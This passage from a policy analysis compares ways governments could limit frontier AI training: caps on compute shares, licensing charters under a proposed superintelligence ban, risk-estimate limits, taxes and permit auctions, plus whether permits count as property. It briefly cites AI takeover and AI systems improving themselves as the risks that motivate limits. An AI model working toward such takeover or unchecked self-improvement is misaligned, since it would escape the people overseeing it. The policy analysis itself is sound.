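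A major advantage of a ceiling is that it treats every company alike. A newcomer that stays under the ceiling doesn't have to buy a permit from a rival, and no company can buy up the right to train.

### Limits on the share of compute

A government could instead limit the share of each company's computing that goes into making better models. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They mean a period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. They think the delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up a more durable system, such as Plan A or the treaty above.

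The companies could keep earning money. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, work on capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Safeguards and other research each rise from 4 to 11 per cent.

In August the AI Futures Project had suggested minimum shares instead. Companies would spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities. They would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions, to stop them from passing off capabilities research as safety work. A company that cheated would pay the whole cost of the research but share the benefits with its competitors. But if companies kept their best code out of these experiments to protect it, the safety research would be less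 useful. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 per cent for safety research and raise it if the arrangement worked.

The minimum for customers also has a loophole. A friendly outside company could pose as a customer, use the model to generate training data and send the data back. The group would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' traffic.

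A percentage does not fix the amount of training. Fifteen per cent of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 261,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in ten weeks, more than all 110 permits allow in a year. The amount would also grow as companies bought chips. Reducing capabilities work from 66 to 15 per cent of capacity cuts it by a factor of 4.4. If a company's capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, though, the work would return to its old level in about 15 months. The government would have to lower the percentage every year, just as it would have to cut the number of permits.

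Compute shares avoid one measurement problem. An auditor can add up chip-hours without knowing how close each chip came to its peak speed, and if the official ratings overstate every chip's speed by 25 per cent, the shares stay the same.

The AI Futures Project also argues that limits on compute apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government could not use them to punish one it disliked. The percentage is the same for every company, but officials still have to decide which projects count towards it. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that many cases are borderline. Equal percentages also favour companies with more chips. OpenAI's 15 per cent is nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI's, and a new company without customers could not meet a requirement to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to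 serve them.

### Permission case by case

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban systems that outperform people at most mental tasks and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop at once, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department.

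In the example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP requires only one permit, so all four developers would need a charter. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the department's secretary could adjust the definition of advanced AI as the technology changed, and would have complete access to companies' data centres and digital systems.

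Under Sanders and Casar's plan, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which they compare to the sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. The plan would also impose a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats' victory in November improves its chances, but Wilkins was unsure whether the party's moderates would support it. The sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January, and President Trump could veto it.

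Case-by-case permission can account for differences that FLOP doesn't measure. An official could approve a weather model and refuse an equally large one trained to break into computers, or approve a run only if the developer improved its security. But charters don't limit total compute unless the department adds a limit. If it gave all four developers charters with no restriction on compute, they would use 160 permits' worth.

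The department would also have wide discretion, which a government could use to help its friends. An unpopular developer can still outbid a popular one in an auction, provided the rules for registering bidders are strict enough to stop officials from excluding it.

The AI Futures Project proposes a system that would leave less to a single official. Several independent groups, each with as much access as an employee, would estimate the risk of a company's work ending in an irreversible catastrophe. The government would average their estimates, giving each group the same weight for every company, and forbid work whose average risk exceeded a set limit. The Project's illustrative limit is 1 per cent a month for each company, which it acknowledges is enormous compared with the 1-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that American aviation rules allow.

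Unlike a fixed share of compute, such a limit would reward a company for choosing a slower but safer method. It could also slow development most when AI systems were highly capable, when the group thinks extra time would be most valuable. A fixed share gains most of its time earlier. But the estimates would be subjective, and companies would press the assessors for lower ones. The group concedes that a malicious or incompetent government would be a greater threat to this system than to a limit on compute.

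### A tax on training

A tax would work like the fee on training compute discussed earlier, which sets the price and lets developers decide how much compute to use. At $13 million per unit of 10²⁵ FLOP, it would raise $1,300 million, close to the auction's revenue. If training turned out to be worth twice as much as the government thought, the tax would raise $1,950 million.

A tax would solve some problems caused by having few bidders. D could always pay the tax and train, so A could not keep it out by buying up permits. A also could not lower the tax rate by pretending to want less compute. A newcomer would pay the same rate as everyone else, though it might have more trouble raising the money.

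A flat tax does not specifically limit the largest run, but a graduated one could. Suppose the rate were $10 million for each of the first 20 units used to train a model and $35 million for each unit after that. No developer in the example values a unit at more than $30 million, so none would use more than 20 units to train a model. A developer that expected one huge model to win the whole market might pay anyway, so a ceiling would be safer.

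Congress usually sets tax rates in law, and it would have to keep raising this one as training became more efficient. It could write a formula for the increases into the law, but legislators might come under pressure to suspend it. Some taxes on AI would barely affect training. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from using AI models could go to the government. A developer could train any number of models without paying such a tax until it earned revenue from them.

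### The six rules side by side

The first table compares how well the rules control training and what each requires the regulator to know.

| Rule | Total training | Largest run | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction of permits | Fixed | Limited only by the supply of permits, unless there is a separate ceiling | Each developer's FLOP |
| Equal ceilings without trade | Fixed for a set list of developers | One developer's allocation | Each developer's FLOP |
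| Ceiling on each run | Grows with the number of runs | Fixed | The compute behind each model |
| Cap on the share for capabilities | Grows with companies' chips | Grows with the company's chips | What all the chips were doing |
| Charter | Fixed only if the department sets a limit | Up to the department | Capabilities, safeguards and plans |
| Tax | Depends on what training is worth | No limit under a flat rate | Each developer's FLOP, and an estimate of demand |

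The next table covers new companies, revenue and opportunities for political favour. Revenue is for the four-developer example.

| Rule | Entry by new companies | Revenue | Where favour could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction of permits | They must outbid others | $1,320 million | Registration of bidders and the size of the limit |
| Equal ceilings without trade | The government must divide the total again | None | Who counts as a developer |
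| Ceiling on each run | Open below the ceiling | None | Exemptions |
| Cap on the share for capabilities | Open, but those with few chips can do little | None | Classification of projects |
| Charter | They need official approval | Fees, if any | Each decision on a charter |
| Tax | They pay the standard rate | $1,300 million at $13 million per unit | Exemptions and deductions |

The auction is the only rule here that both fixes the total and lets a newcomer in without an official deciding how much it deserves. Suppose a fifth company, E, wants 15 permits and values them at $18 million each. In an auction, it wins all 15 at a clearing price of $15 million per permit. A gets 40 permits instead of 50, and D gets 5 instead of 10. Under equal ceilings, E would have to persuade the government to reduce how much four established companies may train. In the auction, E needs $225 million to buy its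 permits, and a rival might bid more just to keep it out.

A government could also use the permit price to judge claims about the cost of its limit. If developers said ten more permits would be worth billions, officials could point out that permits were selling for $12 million each, so ten would be worth about $120 million. This works only if the bids are reasonably honest.

Auction revenue could also pay for inspectors. The $1.32 billion raised in the example would cover the low estimate given earlier for the cost of checking computing clusters ($0.7 billion), but not the high estimate ($6.7 billion).

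The case against trading is that it adds little when there are four developers, may lead to larger training runs, and creates permits that a government might find hard to take back after selling them.

### Whether a permit is property

Under the US Constitution, the government must pay for private property that it takes for public use. The Clean Air Act keeps sulphur allowances outside this rule by defining each one as a "limited authorization" and not a property right. Allowances are also not property under the 2020 law on HFCs and the rules of California's carbon market and RGGI. Companies can still buy and sell allowances like other assets.

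Even if a court considers a permit property, its owner may have no right to compensation if the government abolishes it. For decades, American farmers needed a quota to sell peanuts for food in the domestic market, and could sell or lease the quota to others. Congress abolished the system in 2002 and paid the owners, some of whom sued for more. In 2005 a federal appeals court agreed that the quotas were property, but held that Congress owed no compensation for ending a right that its own programme had created.

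Buyers at an auction might have a stronger claim, because they have paid the government directly. In 2000 the Supreme Court ordered the government to return $156 million that two oil companies had paid for leases to explore off the coast of North Carolina. The government had broken its contracts with the companies when Congress passed a law that delayed their plans. A compute law should therefore state that a permit is a limited authorization and not a contract, and say whether buyers get their money back if the government cancels it. With full refunds, cancelling a year's permits in the example would cost $1,320 million.

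Politicians may compensate permit holders even when the law does not require it. When Congress ended tobacco quotas in 2004, it arranged payments of about $10 billion to quota owners and growers, funded by charges on tobacco companies. The government had originally given those quotas away, so AI developers that had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for permits would have an even stronger case for compensation.

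However, permit owners can also help protect a limit. New York's taxi owners long opposed the sale of more medallions, the permits that every yellow cab needs, because new ones would make theirs less valuable. Developers holding permits for several years might likewise oppose extra sales. Developers with one-year permits would have less to lose when the government tightened the next year's limit, but also less reason to defend the limit.

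Other countries may treat permits differently. In 2012 an English court held, in a case about stolen European carbon allowances, that the allowances were property. Two countries running a joint compute auction would need to agree on the legal status of a permit. Otherwise one government might be able to cancel its developers' permits without compensation while the other had to pay.
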